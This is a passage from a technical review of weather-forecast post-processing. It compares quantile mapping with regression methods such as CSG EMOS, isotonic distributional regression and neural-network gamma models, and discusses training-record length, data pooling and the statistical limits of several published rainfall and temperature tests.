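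The semi-local methods have only a small advantage over the local fit. Lerch and Baran chose the numbers of neighbours and clusters using scores from the test period, which makes the semi-local results look slightly better than they should. But they found similar results over a wide range of settings. In about 0.1% of cases, the local fit produced unusable coefficients, which Lerch and Baran replaced with earlier ones. It also did not work for more complex models with 11 or 15 coefficients.

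*Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts* applies the clustering to rain. Its ensemble forecasts covered only 97 days, far too few for local fits, and Europe is too varied for a single regional fit. The study therefore used a 30-day window and 8,000 clusters of about 45 grid points each. Each fit had five or six coefficients to estimate from an average of 1,363 pairs.

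| Fit for rain | Places × days | Pairs per fit |
|---|---|---|
| Regional, Pacific Northwest | 83 × 70 | up to 5,810 |
| Regional, Hungary | 10 × 55 | 550 |
| Semi-local, Europe | 45 × 30 | 1,363 |
| Local, ECMWF stations | 1 × 1,816 | 1,816 |

The 30-day fit and the five-year fit use similar numbers of pairs, so the window can be short as much because the fit pools places as because it has few coefficients. The pairs aren't independent. If the average correlation between places is 0.1, as assumed earlier, the 1,363 pairs are equivalent to about 250 independent ones, which is still around 40 per coefficient.

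The clusters also depend on the same 30 days. The highest of the 12 rainfall quantiles is near the 92nd percentile, and only two or three days in the window exceed it. Two grid points may therefore share a cluster because the same storms happened to hit or miss both, rather than because their climates or the model's errors there are alike.

### What a longer record adds

A regression that can be fitted to a short record may still benefit from a longer one. Wilks and Hamill tested this with 26 years of daily 15-member reforecasts from a 1998 version of the American global model. For 19 American stations, they trained several kinds of regression on 1, 2, 5, 15 and 25 years of data, and for daily temperature also on just the previous 45 days.

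For daily temperature, training on 15 or 25 years of data improved the scores by about as much as shortening the lead time by one day, with very little difference between 15 and 25 years. The length of the record generally mattered more than the choice of method. With one year of data, the simplest regressions, which ignored the ensemble's spread, worked best, and they needed all the data within 45 days of the target date. With 25 years, fuller models became worthwhile, and a narrower window of 15 days on either side worked best, so the correction could fit the season more closely.

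The results for rain with one year were very poor. The table shows skill relative to climatology, measured by the ranked probability score over three equally likely categories.

| Method | 6–10 days, 1 year | 6–10 days, 25 years | 8–14 days, 1 year | 8–14 days, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ensemble mean only | −5.2% | 2.9% | −9.4% | 1.3% |
| Logistic regression, mean and spread | −19.1% | 1.8% | −26.0% | −0.3% |
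| EMOS with a normal distribution | −15.2% | −10.1% | −14.9% | −8.3% |

With one year of data, every regression did worse than climatology, so coherence depends on having enough data to estimate how far to shrink the forecasts. Wilks and Hamill point out that a month contains barely four independent 8–14-day averages, so the 91 days available from one year amount to about 13 independent cases. Estimating two coefficients from 13 cases adds roughly 2/13, or 15%, to the squared error, which is more than a potential skill of 1% can offset. The observed loss for the simplest regression was about 11 percentage points.

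The forecasts in the last row performed much worse than climatology, even with 25 years of data, because they used a normal distribution, which doesn't suit rain.

Both results are for long-range forecasts, where the signal is weak. For one-day rain forecasts, where the ensemble is much more informative, a few hundred independent pairs may be nearly enough for CSG EMOS. A related abstract, *Statistical Post-Processing of GEFS Ensemble Forecasts for Precipitation Accumulations* (2015), reports that pooling grid points intelligently can partly make up for a shorter set of reforecasts.

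The long record also has to suit the regression. Richardson compared two ways of training the regression for ECMWF temperature forecasts in the winter of 2013–14, one using a rolling window and the other using 20 years of weekly reforecasts, and found no significant difference at any lead time. Combining the two brought no significant gain either. The reforecasts had only five members, too few for a good estimate of the spread, which the temperature regression needs.

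A small reforecast ensemble also lowers the regression slope. The slope is a covariance divided by the variance of the ensemble mean, and that variance is larger when there are fewer members. With the earlier figures for five and 31 members, a slope learned from the smaller ensemble is about 14% too small for the larger one.

### Regression without a fixed shape

Some regressions assume much less than EMOS and therefore need more data. Henzi, Ziegel and Gneiting (2019), in *Isotonic Distributional Regression*, assume only that the chance of exceeding any given amount does not fall as the forecast rises. Their method, IDR, uses no gamma distribution or links, and it has nothing to tune when the only input is a single forecast value.

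IDR sorts the past pairs by forecast and, for each threshold, records whether each outcome reached it. Wherever the frequency of reaching the threshold falls as the forecast rises, IDR averages neighbouring cases until the frequency no longer falls.

| Forecast (mm) | Outcome (mm) | Reached 1 mm? | Fitted chance | Reached 5 mm? | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
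| 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It rained after the 2 mm forecast but not after the 4 mm one, so both get a 50% chance of at least 1 mm. A forecast of 5 mm today lies halfway between 4 and 6 mm, so interpolation gives it a 75% chance of at least 1 mm and a 25% chance of at least 5 mm. Repeating this for every observed amount produces a full CDF for each forecast.

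Henzi and colleagues proved that, among all sets of distributions that obey the ordering, the IDR fit has the lowest mean CRPS on the training data. It is also optimal for many other scores, including the Brier score at every threshold. If the ordering holds, then under mild conditions the fitted CDFs approach the true ones as the sample grows. In their test on ECMWF rainfall forecasts, IDR was competitive with EMOS and other methods designed specifically for rain.

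The example also shows why the method needs a lot of data. For a 12 mm forecast, it would predict 15 mm with 100% probability, because there are no neighbouring cases to average. It would predict the same for any forecast above 12 mm, so it could never predict more than the largest amount on record, as in plain quantile mapping. The error of such a fit typically shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, whereas the error in EMOS coefficients shrinks with the square root. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for EMOS.

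Henzi and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated samples of 600 and 10,000 pairs. With 10,000, averaging the fits to 100 random subsamples of 1,000 gave smoother and more accurate CDFs than one fit to all the data. Using several ensemble members as inputs requires even more data. In one version, an ensemble counts as higher than another only if each of its sorted members is at least as high as the member of the same rank in the other. Many pairs of ensembles then can't be ordered, which leaves fewer cases to average.

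*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* gets its training sample by pooling data from different grid points. It sorts the region's grid points into 12 categories, each meant to represent a broad physical regime, and trains one IDR model for each category. This produces a separate distribution at each grid point, with no ensemble members to show how rainfall at one point is related to rainfall at the next. To forecast the total over a river basin, users have to apply the regression to the basin average instead.

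## Tests of quantile mapping against regression

In theory, a regression with accurate coefficients beats quantile mapping because it uses the pairing of forecasts with outcomes. In practice, forecasters estimate the coefficients from limited data, often pooled from many places, and errors in those estimates can cancel the advantage. Some direct tests have favored regression and others quantile mapping, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how each test pooled its training data.

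### Thirty days of data against twenty years

In *Parametric post-processing of dual-resolution precipitation forecasts*, Szabó, Gascón and Baran (2022) applied CSG EMOS to the European summer forecasts that Gascón and colleagues had already corrected with QM and QM+W. They used the same five mixtures of fine-grid and coarse-grid members. The regression had five coefficients for an ensemble on a single grid and six for one that combined the two grids, because each grid's mean had its own coefficient.

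The methods needed very different records:

| | CSG EMOS | QM | QM+W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past forecasts | Previous 30 days of the ensemble being corrected | Control member of the reforecasts, 9 dates in each of 20 years | The same, plus all 11 reforecast members for the weights |
| Past analyses | 30 days | 180 days | 180 days; 171 for the CDFs that correct the reforecasts |
| Pooling | 8,000 clusters of about 45 grid points | 50 supplemental locations per point | The same for the CDFs; all of Europe for the weights |
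| Data per fit | About 1,363 pairs | 9,000 values per CDF | 9,000 values per CDF (8,550 for the CDFs that correct the reforecasts), plus the histograms |
| Extra model runs | None | 20 years of reforecasts | 20 years of reforecasts |

Szabó and colleagues scored the forecasts from 11 July to 31 August 2016 at 2,370 station points. They couldn't start much earlier, because the forecasts began on 1 June and a ten-day forecast needs about 40 days of history to fill a 30-day window.

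CSG EMOS had a lower mean CRPS than QM and QM+W at all five lead times tested, from one to ten days, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The Brier scores of CSG EMOS and QM+W also did not differ significantly at thresholds of 0.1, 5 or 10 mm. To judge significance, the study recalculated the scores for 2,000 artificial test periods, each assembled from randomly chosen runs of consecutive days, which preserve some of the dependence between one day's weather and the next.

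The test could detect some differences. CSG EMOS significantly beat the raw fine-grid ensemble at lead times of one, three, seven and ten days, but not at five. The gains were small in absolute terms. The plots in the revised manuscript show a mean CRPS of roughly 1.2 to 1.8 mm, depending on lead time, and the largest improvement is about 0.1 mm.

Szabó and colleagues conclude that the regression, using 30 days of data, is "fully able to catch up" with the more complex mapping. This result is useful for a forecasting centre without reforecasts, but less useful as evidence that the two methods are equally good.

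### What a 52-day test can establish

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. Suppose the gap between two methods' average CRPS over Europe varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and the correlation between consecutive days is 0.3. The 52 days would then carry as much information as about 28 independent days, and the standard error of the average gap would be 0.019 mm. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the true gap, that gap would have to be about 0.05 mm, which is half the largest improvement from post-processing.

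To show that the methods are equivalent, a study has to set a limit, the largest difference that users could ignore, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it. With the same invented figures and a limit of 0.02 mm, a study would need about 490 days, or more than five full summers, to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence, even if the true difference were zero. Adding stations would help less than adding days, because one weather system affects many stations at once.

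The test also provides little evidence about how the methods perform in dangerous rain. Its highest threshold was 10 mm in 24 hours, which about 6% of the observations reached. That is around 7,000 cases at each lead time, but they all come from the same 52 days and probably from a few dozen weather systems at most. A considerable difference between the two methods at 50 mm would not affect the published Brier scores and would have very little effect on the CRPS.

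A tie in the European average could also hide regional differences. Szabó and colleagues ran significance tests at each station, but only to compare the regression forecasts from the five ensembles with each other, not with QM+W. The earlier maps showed that QM and QM+W each improved forecasts in some parts of Europe and worsened them in others, so a regional difference between mapping and regression would not be surprising.

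The 30-day window and 8,000 clusters were chosen after trials of several combinations. The 97 days of forecasts were too few to set aside a separate period for those trials, so the chosen values may suit that summer slightly too well. The result also comes from one region, one season and an ensemble with 18 km grid spacing, which ECMWF has since replaced with a 9 km one.

Both methods used data from other grid points, so neither shows how well calibration would work with 30 days or 20 years of data from a single place. The short window worked because the European analysis has a value every 5 km. With observations from the 2,370 stations alone, 30 days would have supplied about 71,000 pairs, or about nine for each of the 8,000 clusters. To have 1,363 pairs per fit, Europe would have had to be divided into only about 52 clusters, each with a much more varied mixture of climates. CSG EMOS therefore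 still relied on a dense analysis, although it didn't need reforecasts.

The study trained the mapping on 20 years of data and the regression on 30 days, so it is hard to tell whether the method or the length of the record mattered. The mapping might have lost little with a shorter record. Sagna and colleagues fitted a quantile mapping to West African reanalysis rainfall using two rainy seasons, then refitted it using all the seasons from 2000 to 2020. Their scores for the location of rain above 20 mm and the detection of days above 20 and 40 mm changed by at most 0.005. Because they pooled neighbouring grid points and adjacent months, even the short record supplied 3,000 to 4,600 values per mapping.

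### The opposite result in the United States

Hamill and Scheuerer ranked the methods differently in *Probabilistic Precipitation Forecast Postprocessing Using Quantile Mapping and Rank-Weighted Best-Member Dressing*. They corrected American, Canadian and ECMWF ensemble forecasts of precipitation for April to June 2016. They applied quantile mapping using data from the previous 60 days and supplemental locations, then weighted the members by rank and dressed them. This method was generally more skilful than a gamma regression with coefficients fitted to data pooled across the United States. The three corrected ensembles combined were about as skilful as the corrected ECMWF ensemble alone.

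The mapping in this test had a much shorter record than the one in Europe, yet it did better than the regression, probably because of how the regression pooled its data. Suppose two places have opposite biases, so that when the ensemble mean is 10 mm at both, an average of 6 mm falls at place A and 12 mm at place B. A regression fitted to both places together, with only the ensemble mean as input, has to forecast the same amount for both, about 9 mm. Mapping with local CDFs can distinguish the two places but doesn't shrink its forecasts towards climatology, so it might forecast 7 mm at A and 14 mm at B.

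| | Place A (mm) | Place B (mm) | Mean squared error (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rain after this forecast | 6 | 12 | |
| Regression pooled over both places | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Mapping with local CDFs | 7 | 14 | 2.5 |
| Regression fitted to each place | 6 | 12 | 0 |

The mapping is much better than the pooled regression here. If the averages were 8.5 and 9.5 mm, the pooled regression would be wrong by only 0.5 mm at each place, while a mapping that overshot by the same proportion would be wrong by about 1.5 mm. Which method does better therefore depends on how much the model's bias varies within the pooled area. A regression fitted to clusters of similar places can come close to the results in the last row if each cluster has enough data. This would explain why clustered regression did at least as well as the mapping in Europe, while nationally pooled regression did worse in the United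 States.

The explanation is plausible, but these two tests can't confirm it. Hamill and Scheuerer also gave their mapping a stencil, weights and dressing, each of which could have helped it outperform the regression. The two tests also used different regressions, since Hamill and Scheuerer's was the more complex gamma method from which Baran and Nemoda later developed CSG EMOS.

### Pooled data with local information

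A later American test used the same 60 days of training data for both methods. Ghazvinian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasts Using Short Training Data*, replaced the straight-line relationships in a gamma regression with a small neural network, which can fit curved relationships between many inputs. The network calculated the three parameters of the censored, shifted gamma distribution from the ensemble mean, the spread, the share of members with rain, and each grid point's latitude, longitude, height and terrain orientation.

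The network was trained on all 13,528 grid points in the contiguous United States together, so 60 days gave about 810,000 pairs. The last six days were set aside to decide when to stop training. Because location was one of its inputs, the network could learn to treat the same forecast differently in Oregon and Florida, unlike a regression with one set of coefficients for the whole country.

The mapping used up to 100 supplemental locations for each point and a 5 × 5 stencil, but no weights. The study also left out dressing, on the assumption that it would not change the ranking. The forecasts came from an older, 11-member version of the American ensemble. The test covered daily totals one to eight days ahead for all of 2017 through 2019, a far longer period than in the other two rain tests.

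Across the country, the network had a better CRPS than the mapping at every lead time. The difference depended strongly on the amount of rain. For more than 0.254 mm in a day, the mapping greatly improved on the raw forecasts. This improvement shrank at higher thresholds, and for more than 50 mm the mapping was generally worse than the raw ensemble. Without the stencil, it was worse than climatology at all lead times. The network improved on the raw forecasts at every threshold.

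Ghazvinian and colleagues trace the failure at high amounts to the mismatch between individual forecasts and outcomes. The model underpredicted a small number of very wet days, so the heaviest analysed amounts were higher than the heaviest forecasts. The mapping therefore raised large forecast amounts. But most large forecasts were already too high, and raising them made the wet bias worse. For amounts above 25 mm, the mapping slightly improved resolution but slightly reduced reliability. The loss of reliability was greater at 50 mm.

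The mapping did better in some places where the raw forecasts were good. It was slightly ahead along the Pacific coast for the chance of any rain, and clearly ahead for heavy rain in the Sierra Nevada, south-eastern Texas and the Carolinas. On 3 January 2017, for example, it located the risk of more than 25 mm in northern California most precisely, while the gamma network gave a positive chance over the entire area. But in the south-eastern United States that day, the mapping gave high probabilities over areas that were much drier.

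The study suggests that supplemental locations helped the mapping in those regions by excluding places with different errors. The network had latitude and terrain as inputs, but 60 days may not have been enough for it to learn every local relationship. Its forecasts were also less sharp, with fewer very high probabilities. Lower sharpness is appropriate where the raw forecasts are poor, but it wastes information where they are good.

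The network won nationally because its gains covered a larger area than its losses. This result partly supports the pooling argument, since a nationally pooled regression with location inputs beat the mapping over most of the country. The exceptions were places where a more selective choice of data seemed to help. The network was also more flexible, so the test does not isolate the effect of the location inputs.

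### Local fits for the Indian monsoon

In *A comparison of two statistical postprocessing methods for heavy-precipitation forecasts over India*, Angus, Widmann and colleagues (2024) fitted both methods separately to each 0.25° grid cell, without pooling. They used one-day forecasts from a 23-member Indian ensemble for the monsoon seasons of 2018 to 2022. They trained on four seasons and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every season.

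The regression was a version of CSG EMOS with the variance linked to the ensemble's spread. The mapping used two gamma distributions for each CDF, one below the 90th percentile and one above it, because a single curve fitted less well. The study trained and scored the methods only on days with rain. Each four-season training set had an average of 258 such days per grid cell.

The regression improved the CRPS of the raw forecasts over most of India, by up to about 40% in some areas. The mapping made it worse over most of the country, by more than 80% in parts of the north-west. The Brier scores for exceeding the local 90th percentile showed much the same pattern. The mapping did best at reproducing the overall distribution of rainfall at each place.

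At a grid cell in Rajasthan, the raw forecasts were too dry at most percentiles, so the mapping raised them. But on many days every ensemble member was already wetter than the observation, and raising the amounts made such days more common. In the nine cells that Angus and colleagues examined in detail, the regression made the rank histograms more even, while the mapping did not improve them and sometimes made them worse.

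This is the clearest result in favour of regression, but the design probably exaggerates the mapping's losses. The observed CDF used every monsoon from 1980 to 2022, while the forecast CDF used only four recent seasons. If those seasons were unusually wet or dry, the mapping would correct the difference as if it were a model error. However, the observed record included the test season, which gave the mapping a small advantage.

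Scoring only wet days is a more serious limitation. A forecaster doesn't know in advance which days will be wet, and a regression trained only on wet days has no false alarms in its training data. The scores therefore measure how well each method predicts the amount of rain when rain is certain, which is easier than producing a daily forecast. They don't show that four monsoon seasons are enough for a local regression that also has to predict dry days.

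In some dry northern areas, climatology beat the raw forecasts and both corrected versions. A regression with accurate coefficients should never do worse than climatology, so the four seasons probably had too few wet days there to estimate the coefficients well.

### Rainfall over a Chinese river basin

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of TIGGE Daily Accumulated Precipitation Forecasts over the Qu River Basin*, compared the methods for average rainfall over one basin of 5,424 km² in eastern China. They calculated the observed average from 17 stations and corrected Chinese, American and ECMWF ensembles of 15, 21 and 51 members respectively. They split the data, which covered May to September of 2009 to 2013, into the "plum rain" season of May and June, when rain belts linger over the area, and the typhoon season of July to September.

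The regression was a six-coefficient gamma method that adjusted the observed climatological distribution using the ensemble mean, the share of members with rain and the disagreement between members. The mapping used empirical CDFs for each member and lead time. Because the study treated the basin as one location, neither method pooled data from different climates.

The ranking depended on the measure:

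| Measure | Better method | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias | Mapping | −0.05 to 0.1 mm; up to 0.7 mm for regression in the plum rain season |
| Root-mean-square error | Regression | Mapping gave poorer heavy-rain forecasts beyond two days |
| Brier skill score at 1, 10 and 20 mm | Regression | Gap narrowed at longer lead times |
| Reliability at five days | Regression | Mapping did not improve it |
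| CRPS | Mixed | In the plum rain season, both were worse than the raw forecasts at most lead times, with mapping slightly ahead |

The mapping also forecast rain above each threshold about as often as it occurred, at every lead time. But it did so mostly by balancing missed events against false alarms, without predicting many more events correctly. For rain above 10 mm, it sometimes turned correct raw forecasts into misses.

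Liu and colleagues do not mention separating training data from test data. If they used the same years for both, the near-zero bias was inevitable, because quantile mapping reproduces the observed distribution of its training set. The regression would have benefited too, since its six coefficients would have fitted some of the noise in the test data.

The CRPS results are also hard to reconcile with the others. Because the CRPS covers all thresholds, a method with better Brier scores at 1, 10 and 20 mm can have a worse CRPS only if it scores much worse at other amounts. Differences in how the study calculated the two scores might explain the discrepancy. The evidence that mapping corrects bias better than it corrects probabilities agrees with the theory, but the size of the regression's advantage is uncertain.

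### Single-value temperature forecasts

Temperature is easier to correct by regression than rain is. *Comparing and Combining Deterministic Surface Temperature Postprocessing Methods over the United States* (Hamill, 2021) tested four corrections on the American ensemble's control forecasts of temperature 2 m above the ground, from 12 hours to five days ahead. The training data covered 2000 to 2018, and the test covered 2019.

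The simplest correction was a decaying average of recent errors. Each day, it updates its estimate of the bias b from the latest forecast f and analysis a:

new b = (1 − α) × old b + α (f − a)

A larger α gives more weight to recent errors. With α = 0.05, about half of the weight falls on the last 14 days. The system has to store only one number for each place and lead time, not an archive of forecasts. Hamill chose the α that worked best at each lead time during the training years.

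The second method was quantile mapping, with each CDF fitted by a mixture of three normal distributions. The third was a linear regression on the forecast temperature. The fourth was a regression on the forecast, the bias estimated by the decaying average, and the mapping's correction. The mapping and both regressions used only a grid point's own data, from the month in question and the months on either side. Each fit had about 1,700 days of data, so pooling was unnecessary.

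All four methods reduced the root-mean-square error of the raw forecasts. The decaying average made three-day forecasts nearly as accurate as raw one-day forecasts. Mapping had slightly larger errors than the decaying average, while both regressions had significantly smaller ones at lead times beyond about a day and a half. The three-input regression had the smallest error overall.

The earlier formulas for inflation show why mapping has only slightly larger errors than regression at short range, where forecasts and observations are highly correlated. If both are normally distributed and their correlation is 0.95, the root-mean-square error of mapping is 1.3% larger than that of regression. At a correlation of 0.8, it is 5.4% larger.

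The three-input regression had smaller errors, but it reduced the day-to-day variation of the forecasts, especially where the temperature varied little. Mapping kept the variation close to what was observed. Hamill suggests that a forecaster concerned with the size of an unusual warm or cold spell might prefer the mapping. This makes sense for a single-value forecast, which, unlike a probability forecast, can show that an extreme is possible only by predicting one.

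Quantile mapping also worked better than regression for some irregular errors. Near Boulder, Colorado, most July forecasts were for warm conditions, so those days largely determined the regression line, which fitted the cooler days poorly. The regression's estimate of the bias swung between too warm and too cold as the forecast temperature changed. The two CDFs used in quantile mapping almost coincided, so the mapping made only small corrections.

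The success of the three-input regression suggests that forecasters can combine the methods. At a given place, month and lead time, the mapping's correction depends only on today's forecast, so it adds no new information about the weather, but it lets a linear regression follow a curve. The decaying average adds information about the errors of recent days. Hamill did not test the regression with each extra input on its own, so the gain from the mapping alone is unknown.

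Mapping and both regressions, which were fitted to the long record from 2000 to 2018, had a slight warm bias in the test year, 2019, apparently because the model's errors had changed. The decaying average adapted to the change and had the smallest bias. It still had larger errors than the regressions at most lead times, so adapting helped less than making the correction depend on the forecast temperature.

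### The tests side by side

The table shows the training data and the result of each test. All the tests concern rain except the last.

| Test | Mapping and its training data | Regression and its training data | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szabó and colleagues | QM and QM+W; 20 years, 50 supplemental locations | CSG EMOS; 30 days, 8,000 clusters | Europe, 52 summer days in 2016 | Regression slightly ahead on CRPS; no significant difference |
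| Hamill and Scheuerer | Mapping, weights and dressing; 60 days, supplemental locations | Gamma regression; coefficients pooled across the United States | United States, April–June 2016 | Mapping generally better |
| Ghazvinian and colleagues | Mapping without weights or dressing; 60 days, up to 100 supplemental locations | Gamma regression with a neural network; 60 days, pooled nationally with location inputs | United States, 2017–2019 | Regression better overall; mapping better in some skilful regions |
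| Angus and colleagues | Local mapping; four seasons of forecasts, 43 of observations | Local CSG EMOS; four seasons | India, wet monsoon days, 2018–2022 | Regression better on CRPS and Brier score; mapping better on overall distribution |
| Liu and colleagues | Mapping for one basin; no separate training period described | Six-coefficient gamma regression; same data | Qu River, May–September 2009–2013 | Regression better on Brier score and reliability; mapping better on bias; CRPS mixed |
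| Hamill | Local mapping; 19 years | Two local linear regressions; 19 years | United States, temperature, 2019 | Regression had smaller errors beyond about 1.5 days; mapping kept more variation |

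## Quantile mapping as a baseline for newer forecasting methods

Several recent studies use quantile mapping as the baseline for evaluating a new method. Others use a closely related correction without calling it quantile mapping. This correction is a common way to calibrate forecasts made several weeks ahead, and it gives the same probabilities as quantile mapping.

### Quintile forecasts as a form of quantile mapping

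Subseasonal forecasts, which look two to six weeks ahead, often give the chance that a week's rainfall or temperature will fall in each fifth, or quintile, of the climatological distribution. The simplest way to estimate these chances is to count the ensemble members that lie between the observed quintile boundaries. If the model is too wet, too many members fall in the wettest quintile. Forecasters can avoid this by counting the unchanged members against the quintile boundaries of the model's own past forecasts, which Chen and colleagues call calibration.

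Mapping the members and counting them against the observed boundaries gives the same result. For a member's forecast x and a cumulative probability q of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8,

x < F_f⁻¹(q) ⇔ F_f(x) < q ⇔ F_o⁻¹(F_f(x)) < F_o⁻¹(q)

The left side compares the raw member with the model's boundary, and the right side compares the mapped member with the observed boundary.

Suppose the boundaries are 4, 9, 15 and 26 mm in the past forecasts and 1, 5, 12 and 30 mm in the analyses. Five members forecast 7, 11, 18, 28 and 35 mm for the week. With interpolation between the boundaries, mapping changes the first three to 3.4, 7.3 and 16.9 mm and moves the other two above 30 mm.

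| Quintile | Raw members, observed boundaries | Raw members, model's boundaries | Mapped members, observed boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driest | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Middle | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Fourth | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Wettest | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The second step of the identity can fail when the observed record contains ties. If more than 20% of past weeks were dry, the lowest observed boundary is 0 mm and no outcome can fall below it. If the model's own lowest boundary is 0.5 mm, a member with 0.3 mm falls below it, but mapping would turn that member into 0 mm, which is not below the observed boundary. This matters mainly in dry regions, since few weeks elsewhere have no rain.

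### Gains over debiased subseasonal forecasts

Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) used "debiased" ECMWF forecasts as a baseline in *Enhancing AI and Dynamical Subseasonal Forecasts with Probabilistic Bias Correction*. This baseline is close to quantile mapping because the forecasts are made by counting ensemble members between quintile boundaries computed from 1,980 reforecast values (20 years, nine dates and 11 members).

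The test covered weekly temperature, rainfall and sea-level pressure for days 19–25 and 26–32, on a global 1.5° grid. It used 939 target dates from 2016 to 2024, with the ERA5 reanalysis as the truth. It scored forecasts by the ranked probability skill score over quintiles, relative to climatology.

The new method, probabilistic bias correction (PBC), averages two corrections. The first subtracts the average error in past probabilities. If the raw ensemble gave an average 30% chance of the driest quintile in past cases and the outcome fell there 20% of the time, this correction subtracts ten percentage points. The second is a regression that predicts whether the outcome will fall below each quintile boundary. Its inputs are the forecast probability, two recent observations and the climatological frequency.

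| Variable | Change in skill from debiased forecasts to PBC | Grid cells with higher skill |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 26–38% higher | 91–92% |
| Sea-level pressure | 16–33% higher | 89–91% |
| Rainfall | From near zero to consistently positive | 98% |

These percentages are relative changes in a small skill score. If the debiased forecasts had a skill of 0.10, a 30% gain would raise it to 0.13 and reduce the error by about 3%, from 90% to 87% of climatology's.

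The earlier Gaussian model suggests how much of such a gain could come just from learning how past forecasts related to outcomes. As before, c is the correlation between two members and r is the correlation between a member and the outcome. The table gives CRPS skill relative to climatology for a large ensemble.

| c | r | Mapped ensemble | Ideal regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
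| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.059 | 0.076 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.003 | 0.025 |

In the second row, regression improves the skill by about 30%, similar to PBC's gain for temperature. In the third row, the mapped forecasts have almost no skill even though the ensemble contains a weak signal, much like the debiased rainfall forecasts. In both cases, regression uses the same ensemble as quantile mapping but does better because it shrinks the forecast towards climatology by the right amount.

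PBC's advantage over the debiased forecasts may therefore come largely from this shrinkage, although its use of recent observations could also help. A regression with the debiased probability as its only input would separate the two effects. For ECMWF temperature and pressure, PBC's regression takes the debiased probability as an input, so half of the method amounts to quantile mapping followed by regression.

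Guan and colleagues also applied PBC to forecasts from PoET, a neural network already trained on past outcomes to correct the ECMWF ensemble. In 2024, PBC improved PoET's temperature skill by only 5–7%, but the gains were still large for pressure (15–24%) and rainfall (70–96%). The two sets of results cover different years, so they are not directly comparable, but the temperature result would be expected if much of the gain over the debiased forecasts came from learning the forecast-outcome relation.

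### Avoiding the reforecast archive

The quintile baseline needs reforecasts to find the model's quintile boundaries. Chen and colleagues designed QuantWeather to avoid the need for reforecasts. It is a neural network trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2021 to predict the probability of each rainfall quintile directly. Training compares these probabilities with the observed quintile, so the network can learn to keep them near 20% when its inputs contain little information about rainfall.

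In tests on 104 start dates in 2022, QuantWeather had higher skill three to six weeks ahead than ECMWF's ensemble and FuXi-S2S, a machine-learning model, over the globe as a whole and over land. The ECMWF and FuXi-S2S forecasts were each corrected with their own quintile boundaries.

QuantWeather also took much less computing time, about 12,000 seconds for the year compared with about 1.5 million for FuXi-S2S and its reforecasts. Skipping 20 years of reforecasts reduces the number of runs by a factor of 21, and using eight members instead of 51 reduces it by another factor of six. These times do not include training.

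The skill comparison is limited because it covers a single year, which contains at most 52 separate weeks, and because the baselines could not learn from past outcomes as QuantWeather did. A regression trained on the same reforecasts would better test whether predicting the quintiles directly improves skill. QuantWeather would still require less computation than any method that needs reforecasts.

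### Ensemble size

Probabilities from counting members also contain sampling noise. If an event has probability p and the M members are independent, the counted probability has variance p(1 − p)/M, which adds to the expected squared error. Climatology's expected squared error is p(1 − p). An unbiased ensemble with no signal therefore has a skill of −1/M, or −0.125 with eight members and −0.02 with 51.

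QuantWeather's global skill was only 0.030–0.033, so even the noise from a 51-member ensemble matters. When Chen and colleagues gave every system eight members, the two baselines had mostly negative skill. But using the same number of members didn't make the comparison fair, because the baselines get their probabilities by counting members, while each QuantWeather run produces a full set of probabilities. Smoothing the baselines' probabilities, or shrinking them with a regression, would have removed some of the noise.

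The effect is larger for very small ensembles. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (Fahad and Singh, 2026) turns the output of a four-member American ensemble into 90 new members using flow matching, in which a neural network gradually transforms random patterns into weather maps. On forecasts for 2021–2025, the 90 members had a CRPS 32% lower than the raw four for rainfall and 34% lower for temperature. Drawing only four of the new members at a time gave reductions of 22% and 26%.

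The expected CRPS of M members drawn from a forecast distribution is

CRPS(M) = CRPS(∞) + E|X − X′| / (2M)

where X and X′ are two independent draws. If the distribution is calibrated, the last term adds a fraction 1/M to the score, which is 25% for four members and about 1% for 90. Quantile mapping corrects the existing members but cannot add more, so comparing four mapped members with 90 generated ones would not be a fair test of the two corrections.

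Using four members on each side only partly solves the problem, because the penalty is smaller for an ensemble with too little spread. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One ensemble draws from that distribution, and an overconfident ensemble draws from one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Ensemble | CRPS, unlimited members | CRPS, four members |
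|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.564 | 0.705 |
| Overconfident | 0.592 | 0.677 |

With four members, the overconfident ensemble gets the better score. The fair CRPS removes this bias by averaging the differences between members over M(M − 1) pairs instead of M². Fahad and Singh define the fair CRPS but report the ordinary CRPS in their tables. Their 90-member ensemble was overconfident, with a spread of 80% of the typical error for rainfall and 70% for temperature. The ordinary CRPS may therefore favor it over the raw ensemble, unless the raw ensemble was even more overconfident.

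### Equal access to past data

A new method can also outperform quantile mapping because it had more data. Fahad and Singh trained both their network and a quantile mapping baseline on 1999–2019, but the network also received sea-surface temperatures, soil moisture and winds from the four weeks before each forecast. If the network outperforms the baseline, the reason could be this extra information, the use of past outcomes or flow matching itself.

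*Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* compares quantile mapping with isotonic distributional regression (IDR) using more closely controlled data. The study corrected ECMWF forecasts towards a satellite rainfall estimate, applying quantile mapping to each of the 50 members and IDR to the ensemble mean. Both methods had 10,000 training points from 2018–2021 for each lead time in each of 12 terrain and rainfall categories.

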